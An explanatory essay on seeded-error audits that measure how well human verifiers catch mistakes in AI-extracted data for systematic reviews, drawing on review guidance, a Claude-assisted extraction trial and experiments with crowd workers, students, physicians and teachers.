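# Seeded-error audits of human checking of AI-extracted data

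## What checking AI extractions means, and why errors are planted

A systematic review gathers the studies that bear on a question, such as whether a treatment works, and combines their results. To do this, the review team first copies specified facts from each study report into a table, including the number of participants, their ages, and the size of the effect. Reviewers call this step extraction. AI systems now do part of it, and a person, the verifier, checks the AI's values against the source document before the team uses them.

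If a trial paper reports that 212 people were randomised and a language model enters 212 under "number randomised", a verifier might check the value against the text and flow diagram before clicking "approve". Another verifier, tired after forty studies, might approve it because it looks plausible. The review's records would be the same in both cases, so nobody reading them later could tell the two approvals apart. If the model had entered 221 instead, the first verifier would probably have corrected it and the second would not have. But the model is usually right, so this difference between verifiers seldom shows up in the records.

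A seeded-error audit can show that difference. Someone other than the verifier changes some of the AI's values to wrong ones, called planted or seeded errors, and keeps a list of the changes. After the verifier has worked through the table, that person counts how many planted errors the verifier flagged or corrected. All planted errors are removed before anyone analyses the data. Mistakes the AI made itself are called natural errors, and the audit is useful only to the extent that how the verifier handles planted errors indicates how they handle natural ones.

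Natural errors can be hard to spot. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, an April 2026 test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic studies, most errors were partly correct answers, such as an average without its range. In others, the models confused a patient's first surgery with the later revision and assigned surgical details to the wrong operation. Such a value does appear in the paper, but it belongs in another cell.

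The usual worry about verifiers is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* raises the same concern about peer review and journal editing, and cites older experiments in which automation increased people's error rates when they deferred to wrong recommendations. A second worry is the prevalence effect, in which people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If that holds for extraction, verifiers would tend to miss a larger share of a better AI's mistakes, because it makes fewer of them.

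Independent double extraction, the older safeguard, has neither weakness in the same form. Two extractors work from the source without seeing each other's values, then resolve the differences. If one of them skips the work, the cell stays empty. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) reports error ranges from earlier research on human extraction: 34–36% for one person working alone, 16–24% when a second person verified the values, and 14–16% with double extraction. The ranges come from several different studies, so I would not rely on the small difference between verification and double extraction. They do suggest that a human check can remove a good part of the errors made by another human. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care, requires double extraction for outcome data and calls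 it "highly desirable" for study characteristics.

### The four outcomes of a check

Each value the AI extracts is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts it or flags it. Suppose a table holds 200 values, 20 of them wrong, and the check gives the following results.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Value is wrong** | Missed error: 6 | Caught error: 14 |
| **Value is right** | Correct acceptance: 171 | False flag: 9 |

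The detection rate is the share of wrong values that the verifier flags or corrects:

detection rate = caught errors ÷ (caught errors + missed errors) = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

The false-flag rate is the share of correct values that the verifier wrongly marks as errors:

false-flag rate = false flags ÷ (false flags + correct acceptances) = 9 ÷ 180 = 5%

Neither rate means much alone. A verifier who flags every value has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false-flag rate of 100%. Approving every value raises no false flags and, in this example, still leaves a table that is 90% correct. An error also counts as caught when the verifier notices it but replaces it with another wrong value, even though this doesn't improve the table.

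An ordinary review log gives only the column totals, here 177 acceptances and 23 flags. From these, a team can calculate the edit rate, which is the share of all AI-extracted values that the verifier changes (11.5% if the verifier changes every flagged value). The log often also gives the time per item, which is the logged time a verifier spends on one value or one study. Both measures are easy to obtain, but neither separates the rows of the table, because the log does not record which values were originally wrong.

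To fill in the rows, somebody has to know the correct answer for some of the values. One way is to have a careful second team extract a sample again from the papers and compare the result with both the AI's original output and the verifier's final version. This has the advantage of using natural errors, but it takes a lot of work. If the AI gets 5% of values wrong, the second team has to extract about 800 values to find 40 errors for testing the verifier. Planting 40 errors supplies 40 test cases with the right answers already on file. Measuring the false-flag rate takes more care, because a flag on an unaltered value may be a false alarm or a natural error, and someone has to go back to the paper to decide which.

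People who ask whether checking is genuine may be asking whether the verifier opened the source, compared the value with it, or in fact catches errors. A verifier can do the first two and still miss an error. Suppose the trial with 212 randomised patients has 198 in its final analysis, and the AI enters 198 under "number randomised". A verifier searches the PDF for 198, finds it in the results table and approves the entry. A verifier can also catch an error without opening the source. For example, one who sees 2,120 participants in a trial at one small hospital may flag the number as implausible.

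A seeded-error audit directly measures only whether the verifier catches the planted errors. A verifier who catches nearly all the errors that can only be found by reading the paper has almost certainly been reading it. A low detection rate is harder to interpret, because the verifier may have skipped the check, misunderstood what the field was for, or looked in the wrong table. The detection rate covers many values, so it cannot show that someone checked a particular one, such as the 212.

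### What the current guidance asks for

In November 2025, four organisations that publish evidence reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint statement on AI, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). They tell review authors to use AI "with human oversight", to justify the choice of tool, and to "describe any steps taken to verify AI-generated outputs", but not how to show that those steps catch errors. A team that approved every value after a glance could write, truthfully enough, that "a reviewer verified all extracted data" and meet the reporting requirement.

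The statement rests on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers for review authors, tool developers and others. Its authors' accounts from 2026 cover tools in more detail than people. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* explains that RAISE currently rates all tools based on large language models as "proceed with mitigations". A team must either have people verify the output or validate the tool by running a small study of its performance within the team's own review. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* distinguishes validation, which concerns whether the tool performs well enough for the review, from verification, which concerns how the review authors checked that the outputs were correct. It lists data extraction under validation.

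Teams may well treat verification and validation as alternatives. The software company Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, which gives the company's own reading of the April 2026 version of RAISE, advises users of its extraction tool to verify 100% of the output or validate the tool as adequate. On that reading, a team that verifies all the output needs no evidence of its own that the AI is accurate in its review. The team relies instead on the verifier to catch the AI's errors, so it matters a good deal whether the verifier does.

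Flemyng treats oversight as achieved once a team has met three other expectations: taking responsibility for the decision to use AI, demonstrating that the tool will not compromise the review, and reporting its use. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, likewise say a team reaches oversight "via all of the above". Oversight in this sense consists of deliberate, documented decisions. That is a defensible meaning of the word, but a team can satisfy it without learning what share of errors its verifiers catch.

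Cochrane has begun to set numerical limits for AI tools in its CESAR study, which tests them on updates of Cochrane reviews. According to Flemyng, the organisers will drop an extraction tool if it correctly extracts less than 92% of the available data or if more than 3% of its values contain major errors. The table of limits does not include any for the person checking the extractions.

Nobody used to demand such a number when humans checked other humans. Cochrane acknowledged in mid-2025 that people tend to assume human reviewers are 100% accurate, and that expertise, experience and fatigue make this rarely true. Cochrane's group for rapid reviews (reviews done on a shortened timetable) relies most heavily on the human check. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) want a human reviewer to verify all AI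 outputs. They call for sustained human oversight "despite its own fallibility", but do not propose a way to measure that fallibility.

An August 2026 comment, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, calls for a more standardised check of Quicker, an AI system that helps to write clinical guidelines and whose numerical extraction reached only about 72% precision. It proposes a short protocol in which human checkers would verify primary outcomes and key effect estimates for the most influential trials. The protocol would settle which values get checked, but it leaves open whether the checking works.

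### Why the accuracy of the whole process hides the verifier

The best-known evidence for AI extraction with a human check comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. They compared two methods in six systematic reviews already under way, on subjects such as bereavement care and infections caught in hospital. In one arm, people extracted the data in the traditional way. In the other, a version of Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded) extracted the data and a human reviewer verified it. Adjudicators who did not know which arm a value came from compared the two sets and checked any differences against the journal article.

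The two arms agreed on 77.2% of the 9,341 data elements from 63 studies in the six reviews. AI extraction plus human verification was 91.0% accurate (95% confidence interval 90.4% to 91.6%), against 89.0% (88.3% to 89.6%) for humans alone. Major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected, made up 2.5% of values in the AI-assisted arm and 2.7% in the human arm. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although it took longer in one review, on nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery (85 minutes against 60), according to Gartlehner's slides.

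This is decent evidence that the combined process was at least as good as the traditional one in those reviews, but we can learn very little from it about the verifiers. The 91.0% accuracy reflects both the AI's extraction and the human's check, and many combinations of AI and human performance could produce it. If we assume for simplicity that the verifiers introduced no new mistakes, then the 9.0% of values still wrong at the end were already wrong when the verifiers received them.

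- If the AI had 9% of values wrong before the check, the verifiers caught nothing.
- If it had 14% wrong, they removed 5 of every 14 errors, a detection rate of 36%.
- If it had 31% wrong, they removed 22 of every 31, or 71%.

I based the last two starting points on published error rates. In the rapid-reviews statement, Gartlehner and colleagues cite a review of AI extraction studies in which the share of incorrect extractions ranged from 4% to 31%, with a median of 14%. With a range this wide, the verifiers could have been diligent or could have made no difference.

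It isn't safe to fill the gap with an AI-only figure from another study either. In an earlier pilot that Gartlehner describes, Claude alone made 6 errors in 160 values from ten open-access trial reports, an accuracy of 96.3%. The lower figure of 91.0% with human checking could mean that checking made the data worse, but more likely the pilot's 16 items per paper were easier than the material in real reviews.

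According to Gartlehner's slides, after a person had finished checking the table in the AI-assisted arm, missed data still accounted for 5.5% of all items, data in the wrong place for 1.8%, and fabricated data for 0.8%. Missed data were unsurprisingly the most common error, because when the AI enters "not reported", the verifier has no number to look up and must search the whole paper for something that may not be there. These figures cover only the errors that remained, and calculating a detection rate also requires the number that checkers caught.

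Newer studies could narrow the gap. CESAR, described in Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, will complete the same kinds of review task by conventional, semi-automated and fully automated methods. Comparing errors with and without the human step would show the net effect of verification. A June 2026 protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, covers 100 trials with 70 data elements each. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6's output from before the human check to test whether the model can find its own mistakes, but the same files would also let the researchers work out how many the human verifier found. These results would describe only the verifiers in those studies, so a team that wants to know how well its own verifiers perform has to test them.

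### Radar screens and program bugs

The idea of testing a checker with known targets is at least as old as SAGE, the American air-defence network of the Cold War. Its operators sat for hours in front of radar screens, waiting for an unidentified aircraft that almost never came. Tests showed that they needed a steady rate of artificial signals to stay alert. Because the system controlled these signals, it could also use them to estimate how well each operator was doing at any time.

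Gerald Weinberg brought the method to software at the start of the 1970s, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, under the name "bebugging". A system would insert random errors into a program, record where they were, and hide the record from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found the planted errors would be used to estimate the rate at which he was removing the unknown ones. Weinberg mainly wanted to train, motivate and evaluate programmers, and to reduce their overconfidence. Programmers who know that somebody else has put errors in the code have a reason to look for them. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM turned seeding into a statistical method for estimating how many real faults were still in a program.

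A seeded-error audit of extraction inherits both purposes, keeping verifiers alert and measuring their ordinary behaviour. These conflict somewhat, because announcing the planted errors serves the first but can interfere with the second. The audit also inherits a problem that Weinberg admitted at the outset: artificial bugs do not imitate real ones as well as a false blip on a radar screen imitates an aircraft.

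## How many planted errors people catch in experiments

Whether catching 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) is a good result depends on how hard the errors were to see and how well other people do on similar work. Four experiments offer figures for comparison. In each, researchers gave people material containing known errors and recorded what they did about them. The materials were emissions tables, typed data sheets, replies to patients and school exercises. None of the participants was checking data for a systematic review, so a team has to allow for the differences before it compares its own verifiers with them.

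### Crowd workers and emissions tables

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the experiment that comes closest to checking AI extractions. They recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a site for paid online tasks. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, in a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked it as correct or incorrect. Under the standard division of emissions, Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and business travel.

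The researchers wrote the "AI" values themselves, without using an AI, so they could decide which values would be wrong and how. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier study of such reports, and they had expert answers for every table. All participants first saw the same three tables, with values that were either all right or all wrong. Only the other seven tables counted towards the performance scores, and four of them had a wrong value.

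Participants caught very different shares of the different types of error:

- **Altered digits:** 82%
- **A value from the wrong cell** (another year or another scope): about 77%
- **A value that broke the definitions:** 31%

A person can catch an altered digit by looking for the number in the table and failing to find it. A value from the wrong cell does appear in the table, so the person also has to read the row and column headings. Definitional errors took more thought, because a value could be under the right year and heading and still break one of the definitions at the bottom of every screen. These required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes. The same people caught 82% of the altered digits, so most of them can't have been approving values unread. They presumably read the values with definitional errors too, and thought they were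 right.

Lack of knowledge also led participants to flag correct values. The value attributed to the AI in BlackBerry's table was correct, but 79% of participants flagged it. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from either the average emissions of the local grid or the specific electricity contracts they have bought.

Because these rates are so far apart, the overall result of an audit depends heavily on the mix of errors. These participants would catch about 16 of 20 altered digits, but working just as carefully, they would catch only about 11 of 20 errors if ten were altered digits and ten were definitional errors.

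Participants correctly judged 66% to 68% of the seven scored values as right or wrong. This is a modest result, since someone who flagged all seven would have scored 57%. If we assume that the four scored errors were one altered digit, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one definitional error, participants caught roughly 67% of them on average. An overall accuracy of 67% would then mean that they also flagged correct values about a third of the time, mostly because of the BlackBerry value. They would have flagged the other two correct values about 10% of the time.

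The percentages come from the 2025 preprint. Beck and colleagues published the final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, and its abstract gives the same number of participants and the same main findings.

This task was easier than verification for a review in several ways. Participants judged one value at a time with the right table already on the screen, whereas a verifier may have to find the table in a long paper and then check dozens of fields. Participants checked only ten values, so they had little time to get tired. More than half of the scored values were wrong, compared with a median of 14% in published studies of AI extraction. If the prevalence effect applies here, participants would have missed more errors at the lower rate. But they had only a short tutorial in emissions accounting, while reviewers usually know their subject and may have written the definitions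 themselves. The 31% is therefore probably too low a benchmark for trained reviewers, and the 82% may be too high for anyone who has to search a whole paper.

### Typed corrections, attitudes, pay and first impressions

Beck and colleagues also tested what affects how well people catch errors. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect, and the other half only had to flag it. The researchers expected the typing requirement to discourage flags. The idea came from survey research, where a second coder often checks a first coder's answers while able to see them. These coders tend to save effort, and agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing.

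Participants who had to type the correct value flagged fewer values and missed more of the errors, a result the published abstract stresses. But these participants also raised fewer false flags, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The typing requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to flag any value, right or wrong. Part of the fall in false flags may instead have come from people looking for the right value to type and finding that the AI's value was correct.

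In a review, the verifier normally has to supply the corrected value for the table, so the participants who had to type are the fairer comparison. A team worried about missed errors could follow the researchers' suggestion and have some people judge the values and others correct the flagged ones.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Of the 3,187 people who answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task, 1,230 went on to check the tables. The more sceptical half of this group caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false flags. Participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. These findings are correlational, so something else about sceptical people could explain the difference. A review team that chooses its most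 enthusiastic AI users as verifiers may be choosing people who miss more errors.

A bonus made no meaningful difference. The researchers offered half the participants an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer was worth only about 7.5 pence to an average participant, so the result is little evidence of what a serious incentive would do. The researchers suggest that people may already have been doing their best on a task that was too hard for them. The definitional errors fit that explanation, since extra effort doesn't help much when someone misunderstands the rule.

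Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong also made almost no difference to how participants performed on the remaining seven tables. The researchers had expected early mistakes to make participants more suspicious. A few errors near the start of a batch may therefore not change how people treat the rest, which is mildly reassuring for auditors. The experiment doesn't show what a long run of correct values does, because everyone met four errors in those seven tables, whereas a verifier checking a good AI system might approve fifty correct values before meeting a wrong one.

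### Whether slower checkers caught more

The researchers recorded how long each participant spent on each screen. The simple comparisons turned up almost nothing:

- Neither total time nor time on the instructions had any noticeable correlation with accuracy (below 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).
- Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong values and 55 seconds on screens with right ones.
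- They spent 55 seconds on average when they judged a value correctly, and also 55 when they got it wrong.
- They took 71 seconds per screen on the first three tables and 48 on the rest, probably because they were still learning the task.

In the regression, however, participants who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but raised more false flags.

These results can both be right because the two calculations treat time differently. The correlation uses the actual number of seconds, so a few extreme times can strongly influence it. The regression sorted participants into four equal groups from fastest to slowest, so someone who left the task open over lunch counts no more than anyone else in the slowest group.

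Correlating time with detection can give a very different result from comparing faster and slower checkers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 40 people take five minutes and catch 50% of the errors, and another 40 take ten minutes and catch 70%. Four more people work at the fast pace and also catch 50%, but they leave partway through, so the log records an hour for each. The correlation between recorded time and detection is exactly zero. But if we split the 84 people into a faster and a slower half by recorded time, the faster half catches 51% of the errors and the slower half 68%.

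Beck and colleagues don't say whether long breaks explain their results. The regression and the simple correlation may also differ because only the regression compared participants of similar age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI. Or the relation may be real but small. With 2,784 participants, even a correlation of 0.04 is about two standard errors from zero, so a regression can detect a relation too weak to be useful for judging any one person.

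Accuracy was much lower on two tables than on the other eight. Among those eight, people were slightly less accurate on the tables that took them longer. A long time can therefore mean that the checker is careful, which would raise accuracy, or that the table is hard, which would lower it. The researchers also didn't assign people to work quickly or slowly, so the regression can't show whether slowing down fast checkers would help.

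### Students checking typed data sheets

In a review, the verifier usually has the AI's value and the paper side by side and compares them by eye. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, tested whether that is a good way to check. They typed 20 data sheets into a computer with deliberate errors, then asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors. The students knew that finding errors was the job. The researchers assigned each of them at random to one of four methods:

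- **Visual checking:** the student compares the entries with the original sheet by eye.
- **Solo read aloud:** the student works alone and reads the data out loud while checking.
- **Partner read aloud:** one person reads the data out while another checks.
- **Double entry:** the student types all the data in again, the computer lists the places where the two versions differ, and the student resolves them.

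Double entry was by far the most accurate method. Solo read aloud was faster but less accurate. It often did much better than partner read aloud, and it did better than visual checking for one type of data. The abstract doesn't give the share of errors each method caught, so these results can't be compared directly with the 82% for altered digits.

Earlier work from the same laboratory had similar results. In *Checking Again Vs. Checking out Loud*, Barchard, Stephens and Ochoa (2017) reported that among 322 people with no experience of data entry, those who used double entry left the fewest errors and were the most likely to end with perfect data. Solo read aloud came second. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues (2016) compared data-checking methods by giving each of 154 undergraduates 20 sheets of 34 items, or 680 values. That is closer to the workload of a real review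 than ten emissions tables.

Double entry probably did well because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing an error. The student types what is on the sheet, and the computer finds the differences between the two entries. The closest equivalent for AI extraction is to have a person extract the same data without seeing the AI's output, then compare the two sets. This would use up much of the time the AI saves, so a team might reserve it for the most important values, such as the main outcomes.

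When students using double entry left errors behind, they had made the two versions match each other, sometimes by adding a new error to the data. Suppose a paper reports 212 participants, the AI enters 221 and the human extractor enters 212. The software reports a mismatch, and the human assumes they mistyped and changes 212 to 221. The two entries now agree, but both are wrong. Barchard and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on matching the entries to the original sheet, and that a new person could resolve the mismatches.

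Data sheets are much simpler than research papers. Each value has a fixed place on the sheet, whereas someone extracting data from a paper may have to decide whether to copy "number randomised" or "number analysed". The ranking of methods therefore applies best to copying errors. If two people misunderstand a definition, they can independently type the same wrong value, and the computer will find no difference between their entries.

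### Physicians checking replies to patients

Some of the lowest detection rates came from the experiment with the most highly trained checkers, a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

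Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts with errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that error.

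In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error, so detection rates for individual errors ranged from 25% to 35%. Only one physician dealt properly with all four errors.

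For each faulty draft, seven to nine of these physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any changes. Since 13 to 15 left each error in place, at least four must have edited the draft and still missed the error. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor found the error, which is one reason edit rates can mislead.

Of the 20 physicians, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. About 22% of the drafts contained errors, a much smaller share than in the emissions experiment and closer to what a verifier of AI extractions would meet. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that we can't attribute the lower detection rate to the smaller share of errors.

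Unlike people verifying extracted data, the physicians mostly had nothing to compare the draft with. A verifier who doubts a sample size can look it up in the paper, but a physician reading a plausible reply about a stomach bug has to think of ketoacidosis unprompted. Three of the four errors were advice that was outdated or missed a danger, which is more like a missing value in an extraction table than a wrong one. Still, most of the physicians missed even the misspelled medicine, which should have been the easiest error to see. The figures are also imprecise, since they come from 20 people and four errors. The one-third figure is best read as a warning about checks that depend on the checker's own knowledge, rather than as a target for extraction.

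### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Even when people can see the right answer, they do not always correct an error fully. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and the rest saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

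They measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the grade at 5 was 3 points away.

| Suggested grade of 5/10 | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers left more of the error in overly harsh grades uncorrected when they thought the grades came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, from a regression estimate of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The plain difference between the two averages is smaller, at 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

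We can't calculate a detection rate from these averages. An average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers fully corrected the grade and the other half left it alone, or that every teacher noticed the problem and moved the grade halfway. Some of the distance may also reflect honest disagreement, since a teacher might give partial credit for an answer that the list marked as incorrect. The researchers allowed for this by moving the fair grade up or down by a point, and the effect of the AI label remained. Data extraction, unlike grading, seldom allows partial corrections. If the paper reports 212 and the AI extracts 221, a checker either corrects the number or leaves it.

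Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", she said. This does not necessarily contradict the emissions experiment, where sceptics caught more errors. She was comparing average responses to two labels, whereas Beck and colleagues compared people who held different views. Teachers as a group could distrust AI and still defer to it, while the most distrustful among them deferred least. There is some sign of this in the lenient case, where teachers who thought better of the grader ended up further from the fair grade.

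The researchers' explanation for the harsh case is less convincing. They argue that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, and that this accounts for most of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The useful finding for someone running an audit is that experienced professionals with a marked answer list beside them often failed to fully correct a wrong number.

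### Comparing an audit result with these figures

The type of error has the best-documented effect on detection, because the same people checked the different types in the same experiment. They caught 82% of the altered digits and 31% of the broken definitions. The evidence on checking methods is also good, because Barchard and colleagues assigned the methods at random.

The effects of expertise and access to the source are much harder to assess. The physicians caught a smaller share of errors than the crowd workers did, but they faced different errors and mostly had no document that held the answer. None of the four experiments gave experts and novices the same errors, or compared people who had the source with people who did not. Expertise probably helps most with definitional errors, where the crowd workers did worst, and access to the source probably helps most with copying errors.

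Participants' expectations also differed across the experiments. The students knew they were looking for errors. The crowd workers had to say whether each value was correct. Their instructions included an example of a wrong value, so they knew errors could occur but not how many to expect. The teachers had to give the grade they thought the work deserved, and the marked list was their clue that 5 was wrong. The physicians had to review and edit the drafts, and neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions any warning about errors.

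A warning probably makes people more alert, though the evidence is indirect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a classification experiment in which 93% of the participants told about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These figures count people who remembered noticing at least one error, so they are not comparable with the detection rates from an audit.

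A team will learn most by comparing its verifiers with these figures one type of error at a time. Suppose a verifier catches 9 of 10 altered digits but only 3 of 10 definitional errors. This is close to how the crowd workers did, and it suggests that the verifier looks at the source but needs clearer definitions or more training. A second verifier who catches 6 of 10 of each type has the same overall detection rate, 60%, but is missing errors that a simple comparison with the paper would reveal, and may not be opening the paper every time. Ten errors of each type are too few to be sure about either verifier, but the team can use the pattern to decide what to look into next.

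| Experiment | Who checked | What they could check against | How they checked | Planted errors | Result | Told to expect errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowd workers | Company table on the same screen | Accepted or flagged each value; half also had to type a correction | Altered digits | 82% caught | Partly: asked if each value was correct, and shown a wrong example |
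| | | | | Value from the wrong cell | About 77% caught | |
| | | | | Value that broke the definitions | 31% caught | |
| Barchard and colleagues | 412 undergraduates | Original data sheets | One of four methods, assigned at random | Data-entry errors | Double entry most accurate | Yes |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Mostly their own knowledge | Edited drafts before "sending" | Wrong, outdated or dangerously incomplete advice | About 33% caught | No warning reported |
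| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | List marking each answer as correct or incorrect | Gave their own grade | Grade wrong by 3 points | Final grades 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average (not a detection rate) | No warning reported |

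## What edit rates and time per item can show

Besides edits and times, some review tools record whether the verifier opened the paper, and a team with two verifiers can compare their decisions. A team can examine these records before planting any errors. The records are sometimes enough to show that nobody checked the data, but they are much weaker evidence that somebody did.

### Edit rate

A verifier changes two kinds of value: wrong values they have caught, and right values they have mistaken for errors. Let p be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate. Caught errors make up p·d of all values. The AI got the other 1 − p right, and the verifier wrongly changes a share f of those. If the verifier changes everything they flag, the edit rate is

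e = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Very different checks can produce almost the same edit rate. Suppose two teams each verify 1,000 values:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (p) | 4% | 12% |
| Detection rate (d) | 75% | 25% |
| False-flag rate (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Caught errors | 30 | 30 |
| False flags (average) | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| **Edit rate (e)** | **3.96%** | **3.88%** |
| **Missed errors** | **10 (1% of values)** | **90 (9% of values)** |

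Team B's verifier misses three-quarters of the errors but makes about as many edits as Team A's, because Team B's AI makes three times as many errors. Both verifiers may also have added errors by replacing right values with wrong ones.

Trends are just as ambiguous. Suppose Team A's edit rate falls from about 4% to about 2.5% over six months. The team may have switched to a model that makes half as many errors (p = 2%), or the verifier may have grown tired and be catching half as many (d = 37.5%). Either change would explain the drop, but the first leaves 0.5% of values wrong and the second leaves 2.5%.

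To tell these apart, the team needs an estimate of p that doesn't depend on the verifier, for example from people who extract a sample of the values again without seeing the AI's output. A published error rate won't do, because AI error rates vary so much between reviews. Since false flags can only add to the edit rate, the detection rate can't be higher than e ÷ p. For Team B this limit is 3.88 ÷ 12, or 32%, which shows that the checking is poor. For Team A the limit is 99%, which rules out almost nothing, so Team A would also have to go back to the papers for the 40 or so values its verifier changed and count how many had been wrong. If 30 of them had been wrong and the table had an estimated 40 errors, the detection rate would be about 75%.

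A long run without any edits is more informative. If errors are scattered at random, a verifier like Team A's would get through 20 values without an edit about 45% of the time, but through 100 values only about 2%. Regulators have used this sign for years. According to the law blog Data Protection Report, the UK's data protection regulator wants monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion, but this check catches only the most extreme cases. When Beck and colleagues left out everyone who had given the same answer for all ten emissions tables, their result on first impressions did not change.

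### What counts as an edit

The formula assumes that an edit means "the verifier thought this value was wrong". Real logs contain other kinds of change. Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, analysed the checking sheets from eight reviews that their company had carried out in 2022 and 2023. People had done the extraction, and other people had checked it. Of the 96,675 data points, 85.52% were correct by the checkers' judgement. The checkers' changes fell into four groups:

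- **Missing data:** the checker found relevant data that the extractor had left out (8.23% of data points).
- **Other changes:** the checker added a comment, for example (3.89%).
- **Wrong values:** the extractor had entered an incorrect value (2.26%).
- **Misplaced values:** the value was right but in the wrong column, for example (0.49%).

A team could report an edit rate of 14% from the same sheets by counting every change, or 2% by counting only wrong values. More than half of the changes filled in missing data, so if a review tool logs changes to existing values but not entries in blank cells, its edit rate will omit the most common correction in these reviews.

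The 2.26% also leaves out any wrong values that the checkers missed, so the extractors' true rate may have been higher.

An edit rate also depends on the unit counted. In these reviews, checkers corrected 14% of the data points, but 59% of the papers had at least one correction. A team that logs only whether a record changed can't calculate the share of values that changed. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used a language model to draft records from research papers, and its authors checked the records against the papers. They changed at least one of 13 fields in 31 of 68 records. Because they did not log changes field by field, the number of edited values could be anywhere from 31 (3.5%) to 403 (46%) of the 884.

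Logging edits by field also helps a team see when many of them have a single cause. In the same project, a second reading found 19 wrong values, all in one field where the AI pipeline had entered "mixed" by default. Nineteen such edits reflect one fault in the pipeline, so they are weaker evidence of a verifier's general alertness than 19 unrelated edits would be.

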